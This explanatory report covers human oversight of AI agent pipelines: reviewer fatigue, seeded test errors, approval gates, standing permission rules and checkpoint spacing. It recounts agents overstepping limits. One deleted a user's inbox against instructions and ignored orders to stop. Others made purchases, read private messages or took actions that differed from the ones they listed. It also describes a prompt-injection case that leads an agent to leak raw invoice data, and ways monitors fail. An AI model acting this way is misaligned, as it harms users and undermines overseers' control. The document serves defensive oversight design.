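If the guard sends the reviewer too few actions, dangerous ones run unseen, but if it sends too many, harmless ones tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. With a capacity of 25, safety peaks at 80 reviews, well after fatigue sets in, because even a tired reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions they review.

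Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says that the peak follows from this assumption. The range of 64% to 72% also depends on the set of actions. Turan chose many hard cases, and two thirds of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. In the claims pipeline, where about one step in 200 contains an error, sending 64% of steps to a person would mean 2,560 reviews a day.

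The model also makes the generous assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything. Anthropic's testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Turan knows of no measured fatigue curve for people reviewing agents' actions, so a company that wants to know when its own reviewers begin to tire has to measure it.

### Seeding known errors

Airports measure how well their screeners catch threats by showing them fake ones. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun or a bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener notices it, and then reveals that it was fake. Many countries require this system, known as threat image projection. At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray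 Baggage Screening?*).

At the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners caught 88% of the fakes. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. After correcting for the mix of hits and misses in the sample, they found that 34% contained a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of fakes projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners who recognise a fake by its flaws will score well without being good at finding weapons. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners, which is another reason not to assume that a high score on fakes means a high catch rate for real threats.

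The claims office can seed errors in the same way. It might show a reviewer a refund of $420 when the correct amount is $240, and record whether the reviewer stops it. The software should change only what the reviewer sees, as in Anthropic's study, so that approving a seeded error never sends money. Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded errors, but not which items are seeded.

The seeded errors should resemble the real errors in the table of steps, including the less visible ones, but they should also be clearly wrong. Turan had a language model classify the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, and the three sets of answers agreed only moderately. If staff could reasonably disagree about whether a goodwill payment is an error, approving it shows little about a reviewer's attention.

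To find out how workload affects the catch rate, the office has to vary it. Suppose staff do 60, 100 or 140 reviews a day in the same number of hours, with the busy and quiet days in random order. Seeds make up 5% of the queue every day, because a change in how common errors are could itself change the catch rate. Chance also decides where in the queue each seed goes. For a catch rate *c* measured with *s* seeds, the 95% interval is roughly

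*c* ± 1.96 × √(*c*(1 − *c*) / *s*).

After 80 working days, the results might look like this:

| Reviews a day | Days | Seeded errors | Caught | Catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 37 | 62% | 49% to 74% |
| 100 | 40 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| 140 | 20 | 140 | 56 | 40% | 32% to 48% |

The catch rate is about the same at 60 and 100 reviews and clearly lower at 140. Leaving aside the reviews spent on seeds, 100 gates before irreversible steps would prevent 100 × $30 = $3,000 in losses a day. At a 40% catch rate each gate prevents $20 in losses, so 140 gates would prevent $2,800. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out a small gain from the extra 40 reviews, but there is no sign of one. The office should set its limit at 100 a day, and could try 120 later to find more precisely where the decline begins.

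A decline within a day is harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 65% in the morning to 55% in the afternoon, the office would need a total of about 370 morning seeds and 370 afternoon seeds. At five seeds a day, that would take about 150 working days. Detecting a drop as steep as the one among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, would take only about 100 seeds in each group. A small office can therefore expect to notice a steep drop in attention, but probably not a modest one.

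A test with seeded errors should also record the false alarm rate, which is how often reviewers reject sound work. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues, for instance, flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory.

### How seeding changes the catch rate

Seeding makes errors more common, which may make reviewers more alert. Without seeds, 100 gates before irreversible steps would contain an average of one error a day. Five seeds raise the total to about six. If reviewers respond as people do in search experiments, the measured 60% is higher than their catch rate would be without seeds, and it applies only while the seeding continues.

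Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls, and one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers added displays with known targets and showed people the answer afterwards, people found a larger share of the other targets, with no noticeable rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, people improved mostly on the kind that appeared more often among the known ones. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from feedback alone.

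Seeding may therefore improve reviewing as well as measure it, but mainly for errors that resemble the seeds. If the office seeded only wrong amounts, its clerks might get better at checking amounts while continuing to miss wrong bank accounts. They would score well on the seeds, so nobody would have reason to look for the problem. Rotating through all the kinds of error in the table would reduce this risk, but it would leave fewer seeds for measuring each kind.

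The benefit isn't assured in professional work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better at detecting cancers than having two people read each scan. At the claims office, five seeds a day would also replace five reviews that would have averted $150 in losses. That seems reasonable for a few months to set the limit. After that, one or two a day might be enough to reveal a large drop.

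### Warning signs in everyday records

Results from seeded errors accumulate slowly, but the review software produces other evidence every day. The approval rate is the easiest to collect, though also the easiest to misread. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject plans far more often. By itself, 97% doesn't show that people have stopped reading, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of refunds if 1% were wrong. A high approval rate is a warning when reviewers reject a smaller share of the steps than is expected to be wrong. For example, if a tested risk score sends staff a queue in which 10% of the steps are wrong, and they approve 99% of it, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

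Reading times are more direct evidence. At 240 words a minute, a 1,200-word claim file takes five minutes to read. A clerk who approves it after 20 seconds has had time to read about 80 words. An experienced clerk may know exactly which line to check, so some quick approvals are legitimate. A sudden change in one person's times is therefore probably more informative than a time below a fixed minimum. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people had been answering faster just before they missed a rare target than just before they found one.

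A growing queue often comes before both. If 110 steps a day arrive for staff who can review 100, the backlog after 20 working days is 200 steps, or two days of work. Claims wait, customers complain, and the obvious way to catch up is to read less of each file. People may also avoid being asked at all. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An office should count these standing approvals along with the ordinary ones, or its approval rate will leave out the steps that nobody looked at.

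When these signs appear, the limit is probably too high or the queue contains too many harmless steps. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Forcing people to slow down has a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. Making people respond more slowly was one of the six that failed. The one that worked gave people bursts of frequent targets with feedback, but it also increased false alarms.

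## Stopping the pipeline before steps that cannot be undone

A gate before an irreversible step is the last review that can still prevent the loss, wherever in the run the error began.

But with 100 reviews a day for 300 irreversible steps, the claims office can avert only $3,000 of the $15,000 it expects to lose on those steps daily. To reduce the other $12,000 without hiring more clerks, it has to make some of the steps reversible.

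### Why an instruction is not a gate

In 2026, an AI safety director at Meta told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting" on her email. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case as a sign that a written instruction doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can do.

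The agent could delete messages without approval, so the only safeguard was a one-sentence instruction that the model had to follow. A model can misread an instruction, give more weight to a different one, or lose it when software shortens the record of a long session. The claims office would have the same problem if it wrote "ask a clerk before paying" in the agent's instructions but also gave the agent the banking password.

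A real gate is part of the software that carries out the action. OpenAI's developer guide, *Guardrails and human review*, describes software that pauses before running a protected tool, such as one that cancels orders. It records the agent's request, saves the state of the run, and continues from that state once a person has approved or rejected the request. The guide also warns that some automatic checks cover only the first agent in a chain, or only the agent that writes the final answer, so it recommends placing the check next to the tool that causes the effect. At the claims office, the payment system itself should reject any refund that lacks a clerk's approval, whichever agent requests it.

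The approval should also cover only the amount and the bank account that the clerk saw. If the agent changes either one afterwards, it needs a new approval.

Someone also has to decide what happens when no clerk answers. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For a refund, the safe default is not to pay. For other steps, such as blocking a stolen bank card, a longer wait does more harm, so a gate may be the wrong control.

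### Listing the irreversible steps

AWS sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility: actions that run freely, actions that run while an operator receives a notice, and actions that wait for approval. To sort them, a company first needs a complete list. A log of past runs is a tempting place to start, but it leaves out everything the agent could do and hasn't done yet. The list should start from what the agent has access to:

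1. Write down every tool, account and permission the agent can use, including any that its task doesn't require.
2. For each one, note every way it could delete something, pay someone, publish or send something, or change who has access.
3. For each of these effects, note who could undo it, how long that would take and what it would cost, then mark the step as reversible or irreversible.
4. Add steps that destroy or hide evidence.
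5. Add steps that other people or programs act on at once.
6. Test the steps marked as reversible by undoing each of them on a copy of the system.

The second point is about an action's effects because its name can be misleading. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation. Software can help sort actions but makes mistakes. Yan built a program that used a language model to sort tools by their names and descriptions, then simulated rules that banned one type of action at a time. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked.

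Steps that destroy evidence are easy to overlook because they may do little harm themselves. Once the warehouse destroys a customer's returned goods, no one can check whether they were damaged. If the agent replaces the customer's letter with its own summary, an auditor can no longer find out whether the agent misread the letter. Any estimate of the harm from such a step should include the errors it would conceal.

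Other steps can be reversed, but not in time to prevent harm. A clerk can correct a supplier's bank details in a few seconds, but if a payment program reads those details every hour, the next batch of payments may go to the wrong account before anyone notices the error. Similarly, a company can withdraw a stranger's access to a folder immediately, but it can't retrieve files the stranger has already copied.

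### Making steps reversible

Before assigning any reviews, the company should see how many steps it can take off the list. The simplest way is to remove permissions. The claims agent has no reason to delete customers' letters, so it shouldn't be able to. Several measures can reduce the harm from steps the agent does need, though each leaves something irreversible.

| Measure | How it works | What remains irreversible |
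|---|---|---|
| Drafts | The agent writes a letter but has no means of sending it | Sending the letter, which somebody still has to do |
| Delayed sending | A message or payment waits for an hour or a day, and staff can cancel it | The whole step, if nobody notices the error in time |
| Backups | Software copies the data before the agent changes it | Work done since the last copy, and anything that has already left the company |
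| Dry runs | The agent runs a command in a test mode that lists what would change | The real run, which may have different effects if the data has changed since |
| Spending limits | The bank refuses payments above a set amount | Every payment below the limit |

Backups protect the data only if the agent can't delete them too. Delays can cause little disruption, and Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel an action. But a delay prevents a loss only if something reveals the error before the delay ends.

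Suppose the warehouse keeps damaged goods for 30 days after the agent orders their destruction, and stock counts and complaints reveal 80% of the wrong orders in that time. The expected loss from these orders falls from $5,000 to $1,000 a day. The delay saves $4,000 a day before storage costs, more than the office's 100 gates save, and requires no reviews.

The delay also means that the office should move its reviews from destruction orders to refunds and letters. Because 80% of the wrong orders are caught anyway, a gate before a destruction order averts an expected loss of only 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6, while a gate before a refund or a letter still averts $30.

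A spending limit on each action doesn't limit the total. With a limit of $2,000 per refund, the agent could still pay the same customer $1,900 five times. A second limit on each customer's monthly total would stop that, but someone has to anticipate repeated refunds in order to set it.

### When harmless steps add up to harm

The main weakness of gates is that the reviewer sees only one step, which may look fine even if it causes harm in combination with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files,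 the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

The researchers tested whether a better approval screen would help people notice such cases. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. Some of the harmful requests were wrong on their own, and others were wrong only in combination with earlier steps.

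| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence of approving | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

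In the auditor example, the last screen would show the reviewer that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. It wouldn't show whether sending it would break the user's rule.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Whether arranging the facts around the consequence also helped is less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the consequence screen and 39 of 120 with the log. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen. This is discouraging because long pipelines are likely to produce such chains, though 30 requests are too few to settle the matter.

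The volunteers also refused some harmless requests. If the claims office's clerks refused 14% of sound steps, as volunteers did with the consequence screen, 100 gates a day would produce about 14 needless refusals and stop less than one error. Clerks who rarely see errors would probably refuse less often than volunteers who knew to expect them, but they would also miss more errors.

The consequence screen relies on a monitoring program that records where the contents of each file came from. Hossain and colleagues also tested this program as a gate with no person involved, on two small open models. In 120 runs containing an attack, one model carried out the harmful action 52 times without the gate and 6 times with it. The gate also stopped a little legitimate work, reducing the number of harmless tasks completed from 104 to 100 out of 120.

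The monitor recognised 69 of 80 harmful combinations with its full record of the run, but only 16 without the history of earlier steps. Without the user's own restrictions, it recognised 30 and raised more false alarms. When part of the log was missing, it recognised 51, and only 77% of harmless tasks finished because the gate blocked anything the monitor couldn't judge.

Clerks need the same kind of history. A request for a $1,900 refund should appear next to the original claim form, the customer's other refunds that month and any recent change to the bank details, so that the clerk has a fair chance of noticing a fifth refund to the same customer. The amount and name alone would not show this.

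### Rules that people set in advance

Approving steps one at a time is slow, so some agent products let people set standing rules. In August 2026, Yan tested whether such rules give better protection. In the test, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The agent attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required for the day's goals. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for.

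One group approved or refused every action. In another group, a language model let eight actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. The people in the last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

| | Approved each action | Model screened first | Own standing rules |
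|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The 14.5-point gap with the model-screened group is less certain because it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

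People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule.

It isn't clear why people with rules approved more. Some of the people most opposed to an action had chosen "never" and so didn't see the prompt, which would raise the approval rate among the rest. But that can't explain why the group blocked less in total, because the total includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's study can't test this because it compared whole systems that differed in several ways.

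Yan also added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, which could have distorted the comparison, but the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among those assigned at random. The actions were simulated, and people might be more careful when their own money or files are at risk.

A gate works like an "ask" rule, and the results suggest using it only where the answer depends on the case. Both actions that touched private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping any necessary work, but only 10 of 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". In total, "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions but also 11 required ones. Still, if the claims office knows it never wants the agent to do something, it should make the action impossible instead of sending clerks requests they might approve.

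The participants' own impressions would not have revealed the problem. People in all three groups reported a high level of control.

### Pauses in surgery and inspections at NASA

Surgical teams stop at similar points. Under the World Health Organization's checklist, they pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Before the incision, they confirm they have the right patient, operation and part of the body.

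Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, according to *Systematic review of safety checklists for use by medical care teams*. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied hospitals in Ontario, Canada, before and after they adopted checklists. This was the largest of the 13 studies in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, with 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after. Complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82% and deaths from 0.71% to 0.65%, but both differences could be due to chance.

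Other results are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a US study of 6,935 operations. In that study, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but the infection rate across all the operations barely changed.

Haynes and Urbach both compared outcomes before and after the change, so other changes in the hospitals could have affected either result. Haynes's hospitals also started with far more complications, which left more room for improvement. Teams in a research project may also have carried out the checks more carefully than teams following a new requirement. If so, adding a gate to a pipeline guarantees only that the run will stop there, and any benefit depends on what the reviewer does during the stop.

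Gates can weaken over time, as they did at NASA. Government inspectors had to approve work at certain mandatory points while technicians prepared a space shuttle for flight. After the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the Kennedy Space Center had cut these inspection points by more than 80%. The Marshall Space Flight Center had cut them from 49,000 in 1990 to 13,700 in 2002. An appendix to the report, *Maintenance, Material, and Management Inputs* (2003), lists 44,000 NASA inspections at Kennedy in 1989 and about 8,500 by the time of the investigation. Those 8,500 covered roughly 1% of the 730,000 tasks needed to prepare one shuttle.

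The board described these problems as unrelated to the accident, so the cuts aren't evidence that fewer inspections destroyed Columbia. But it warned that the problems could contribute to a future accident, and its findings describe several ways a gate can fail while still formally in place.

Marshall, for example, made its mandatory points optional. One contractor gave the inspectors 15 minutes' notice and, by agreement, did not wait for them to arrive. The list of inspections was also out of date. It lacked many critical items and included redundant inspections, and nobody had to review it regularly. A claims office would create a similar gap if it gave its agent a new tool without updating the list of irreversible steps.

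Inspectors at Kennedy also rejected almost nothing, recording 20 rejections in 141,127 inspections (0.014%), a rate the board considered statistically improbable. Managers had discouraged them from rejecting work and told them to help contractors fix problems instead. The repairs may have been good, but NASA lost its record of what had gone wrong and how often. A similar record is lost when a clerk corrects a refund from $420 to $240 and then clicks "approve". The customer receives the right amount, but the log shows the agent's work as correct. The software should record the correction as a rejection.

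### What official texts ask for

Official texts call for human control over important actions, but mostly leave organisations to decide which actions those are. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also requires oversight measures to fit the system's risks and degree of autonomy, but it has no general list of steps that need approval. Many systems used for hiring or for judging whether someone can repay a loan are high-risk, but an agent that handles claims for damaged goods probably would not be.

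Article 14 doesn't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products as safety components. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 14.

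Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gives more specific guidance on agents. It calls on organisations to define the points at which an agent needs human approval, especially before sensitive actions. It lists four triggers: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits the user has set.

Researchers, officials and AI developers from 13 countries contributed to a consensus report after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. It recommends that humans make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. It also says that organisations can relax approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated its reliability. Kennedy's inspection records show why a high approval rate isn't enough to demonstrate reliability.

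## Reviewing at set points: the plan, the middle and the end

A gate before a refund can stop the payment, but it comes too late to save work built on an earlier mistake. A review at a set point can come sooner. A company can review the plan before work starts, the work so far at one or more checkpoints, or the finished result.

| Set point in a 40-step claim | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can still change | What the reviewer can't see |
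|---|---|---|---|
| The plan, before step 1 | The goal, the order of the work and the assumptions | Everything, at almost no cost | Mistakes the agent hasn't made yet |
| A checkpoint after step 20 | The documents and figures the agent has used so far | The second half, and the first half if the agent redoes it | Mistakes in the second half |
| The result, after step 40 | The whole claim, and whether its parts agree | Only the reversible steps | Mistakes that leave the result looking right |

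Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agent products in *When Should Users Check?* and found that most ran a task from start to finish, leaving the checking until the end. The few that paused did so because they couldn't continue without something, such as a password. But Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors. If an agent misreads a quantity and issues the wrong refund, the file it leaves behind can still be complete and consistent.

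### How closely people read plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a single command. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. If that is right, it is a strong argument for reviewing plans.

However, Anthropic also says that most permission requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a low rejection rate may simply be correct.

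Plans also give people more to object to. Suppose a plan contains 16 separate decisions, a user finds each one unacceptable 3% of the time, and one bad decision is enough to reject the plan. The user then rejects 1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39% of plans. The figure of 16 is invented, but the example shows that people could reject plans more often than single commands without reading them more closely.

A reviewer may also reject a plan that isn't wrong. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described planning with an agent as a negotiation. They asked the agent why it proposed a certain code structure, requested more detail and sometimes wrote part of the solution themselves. Each round could count as a rejection, even if the developer only wanted more detail.

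In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach, and they warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue. A count of rejections alone can't separate the two kinds of rejection or identify approvals given out of fatigue.

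The 39% shows that people often use plan reviews to change what the agent is about to do. It doesn't measure the share of bad plans that reviewers catch, because nobody knows how many plans were bad. A company could measure that share by putting known errors into plans, such as leaving out a check of the delivery record.

Plan review is attractive even without a known catch rate, because changing a plan takes little work and, as Wang and colleagues found, wrong assumptions can start there. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes developers who use other models to look for such assumptions, including one who has one model write the plan and another criticise it until the two agree. Agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, since two models can share the same wrong assumption.

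In a repetitive pipeline, one plan review can also cover many runs. The claims agent handles its 100 daily claims in much the same way, so staff could review the plan whenever it changes instead of 100 times a day.

### When the agent doesn't follow the plan

Approving a plan protects against a bad approach only if the agent then follows it. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that several developers assumed it would, and judged the finished work partly by the quality of the plan, which is much quicker to check than the code. One developer said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does in between."

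The interviews can't show how common this is, especially since 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers. But other developers in the study had seen agents depart from their instructions. One described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project, forgot it hours later and decided differently elsewhere.

Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use agents and found that the most frequent error was a mismatch between the action the agent listed and the one it took. In one travel booking, the activity list gave 4 July as the start date but the screenshot showed 9 July selected, so a reviewer who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

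Some developers try to prevent drift by consulting the plan throughout the work. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* refers to a detailed plan at each step instead of relying on the agent to remember it. This may help with forgotten decisions, but it can't prevent simple slips. The claims agent might follow a sound plan exactly and still read 12 damaged crates as 21. To find that error, somebody has to compare the agent's figure with the form.

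### How far apart to place checkpoints

If checkpoints are too close together, they waste the reviewer's time, but if they are too far apart, the agent has to redo more work after an error. A short calculation gives the best spacing. Suppose a reviewer checks the work every *n* steps, each check takes *k* minutes, each step has a chance *e* of an error, and redoing a step takes *r* minutes. Checking then takes *k*/*n* minutes per step.

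An error is equally likely to occur anywhere between two checks, so on average the agent has to redo half of that stretch, or *n*/2 steps. The expected time for redoing work is therefore *ern*/2 minutes per step, and the total is

*k*/*n* + *ern*/2.

The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which happens at

*n* = √(2*k*/(*er*)).

If a check takes 5 minutes, 1% of steps contain an error and redoing a step takes 1 minute, the best gap between checks is √(10/0.01) ≈ 32 steps. Quadrupling the error rate to 4% only halves the gap, to about 16 steps.

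The rule works even with rough estimates. In the 1% case, checking and redoing took a total of 0.32 minutes per step at the best gap of 32 steps. Waiting 40 steps instead would raise the total by about 3%, and even doubling or halving the gap raises it by only about a quarter. A checkpoint can therefore be moved to a natural break in the work. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues divided tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, and the end of such a piece is a good place for a check.

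The *k* in the formula is only the part of a check that stays the same no matter how many steps the check covers, such as opening the file and remembering what the claim is about. Reading the steps takes about the same total time wherever the checks fall, so it doesn't affect the best gap between checks.

The rule comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), which is about computers that save their work at intervals during long calculations, so that a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. The best interval is approximately √(2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures). An agent that makes an error in 1% of its one-minute steps goes 100 minutes between errors on average. If each check takes five minutes, the formula gives √(2 × 5 × 100) ≈ 32 minutes, or the same 32 steps.

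Daly refined the calculation in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006). According to *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013), the refinement accounts for the time a computer needs to recover. Including recovery time often makes little difference. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues consider a system that fails once an hour and takes one second to save its work. Under the original rule, it should save every 1.4 minutes. Allowing for a four-minute recovery, and maximising the share of time the system does useful work, changes this to 1.5 minutes.

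An agent's errors differ from crashes because they can go unnoticed. If a computer saves its work before detecting an error, the saved copy contains that error. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping more than one saved copy. In their example, a two-minute delay in detecting errors lengthens the best interval between saves from 1.4 minutes to just over two. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's formula remains a good approximation however late errors are detected.

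The claims office should likewise keep the state of each run at every checkpoint, in case a clerk later finds an error that an earlier check missed. It should also test whether its agent can resume from the middle. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent didn't recover after being corrected partway through, so the developer had to stop it and start again. If every error sends the agent back to the last checkpoint, it has to redo the whole stretch instead of half of it, and the best gap between checkpoints in the 1% case falls from 32 steps to 22.

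### A schedule based on how people check

The square-root rule treats all steps alike. Zhou and colleagues developed a method that can use a different error rate and different costs for each step. They based it on watching eight people use three agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most of the 40 trials followed the same sequence:

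1. Confirm: the person compares the result so far with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if something is wrong, they go through the steps in order until they find the first error.
3. Correct: they tell the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

The method calculates how much time this sequence can be expected to take under different schedules. Suppose a person has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

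T[*i*, *j*] = time to confirm
+ (chance that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct) × (best time from *j*)
+ sum, over steps *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of (chance that the first error is at *m*) × (time to diagnose, correct and redo + best time from *m* − 1).

The best time from a step is the lowest value of T over all possible places for the next check. The pipeline always ends with a check, so the program starts with the last step and works backwards. For each step, it records where the next check should go if everything so far is right. If a person finds an error, the program looks up the best next check from the last correct step.

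Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with a task of five steps, which succeed 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. In their solution, a person who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. Steps 4 and 5 share a check because there is a 72% chance that both succeed, so an extra check between them would usually find no error.

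Solving the published equation by hand confirms the jump from step 3 to step 5, which takes about 2.4 units, compared with 3.0 if there is a check after step 4. From step 2, however, waiting until step 5 takes less time (3.2 units) than checking after step 3 (3.7 units). The example is therefore more useful for illustrating the method than as a schedule to copy.

In the researchers' simulations, checks were closer together around a group of unreliable steps and further apart where confirming took longer. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the method placed a check after nearly every step when steps were right 70% of the time or less, but only at the end when they were right 99% of the time. The square-root rule gives roughly similar results. With the same ten seconds to confirm and ten to redo a step, it places checks 14 steps apart at 99% accuracy, which is nearly the length of the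 task.

### Testing the schedule on people

The researchers then compared this schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community to supervise a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every task once with each kind of schedule, plus one trial without an error. The researchers decided in advance where the errors would occur.

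| | Check only at the end | Checks along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 265 seconds | 229 seconds |
| People who preferred it | 7 of 48 | 39 of 48 |

Checks along the way reduced the average time by 13.54%. People spent more time in total confirming but less time diagnosing errors, and the agent had less work to redo. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average because people only had to think about the most recent steps.

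Checks along the way cut the task time by about 29% when the error came early, but by only about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made the task 4.5% slower, because people had stopped to check work that was still correct. This fits the square-root rule, since an early error leaves the most work to redo.

The 13.54% may not fully apply to better agents. The researchers set the schedules for agents that got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so only about a third of runs would be free of errors. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error. With a more accurate agent, people would more often check and find no error, and the time saved would shrink or disappear.

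The experiment also didn't compare the calculated schedule with a simpler one, such as a check every five steps. In a separate simulation, the researchers tried schedules with randomly placed checks, ranging from about one check in total to one after every step. The calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best of these in all three tasks. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing a sensible number of checks, which people can do with the square-root rule and no program. Calculating exact positions is more worthwhile when some steps are known to be much less reliable than others.

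### Checkpoints for finding out which step failed

Checkpoints can also help a company learn where its agent goes wrong, even if they come too late to prevent a loss. Emadi showed that the final result of a long chain carries very little information about its early steps, and worked out where to place checkpoints to recover that information.

A checkpoint shortens the distance between a step and the next evidence about it. The step furthest from its next checkpoint is the hardest to judge. If every step blurs the evidence equally, spacing the checkpoints evenly gives the best protection against the worst case, because it makes the longest gap as short as possible.

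In the earlier example of the 40-step claim, 85% of the signal survives each step. With checkpoints after steps 10, 20 and 30, about 20% of the signal from the hardest steps reaches the next checkpoint, compared with 0.15% if the only evidence is the final result. If the three checkpoints come after steps 5, 10 and 15 instead, the last gap is 25 steps long, and less than 2% of the signal survives it.

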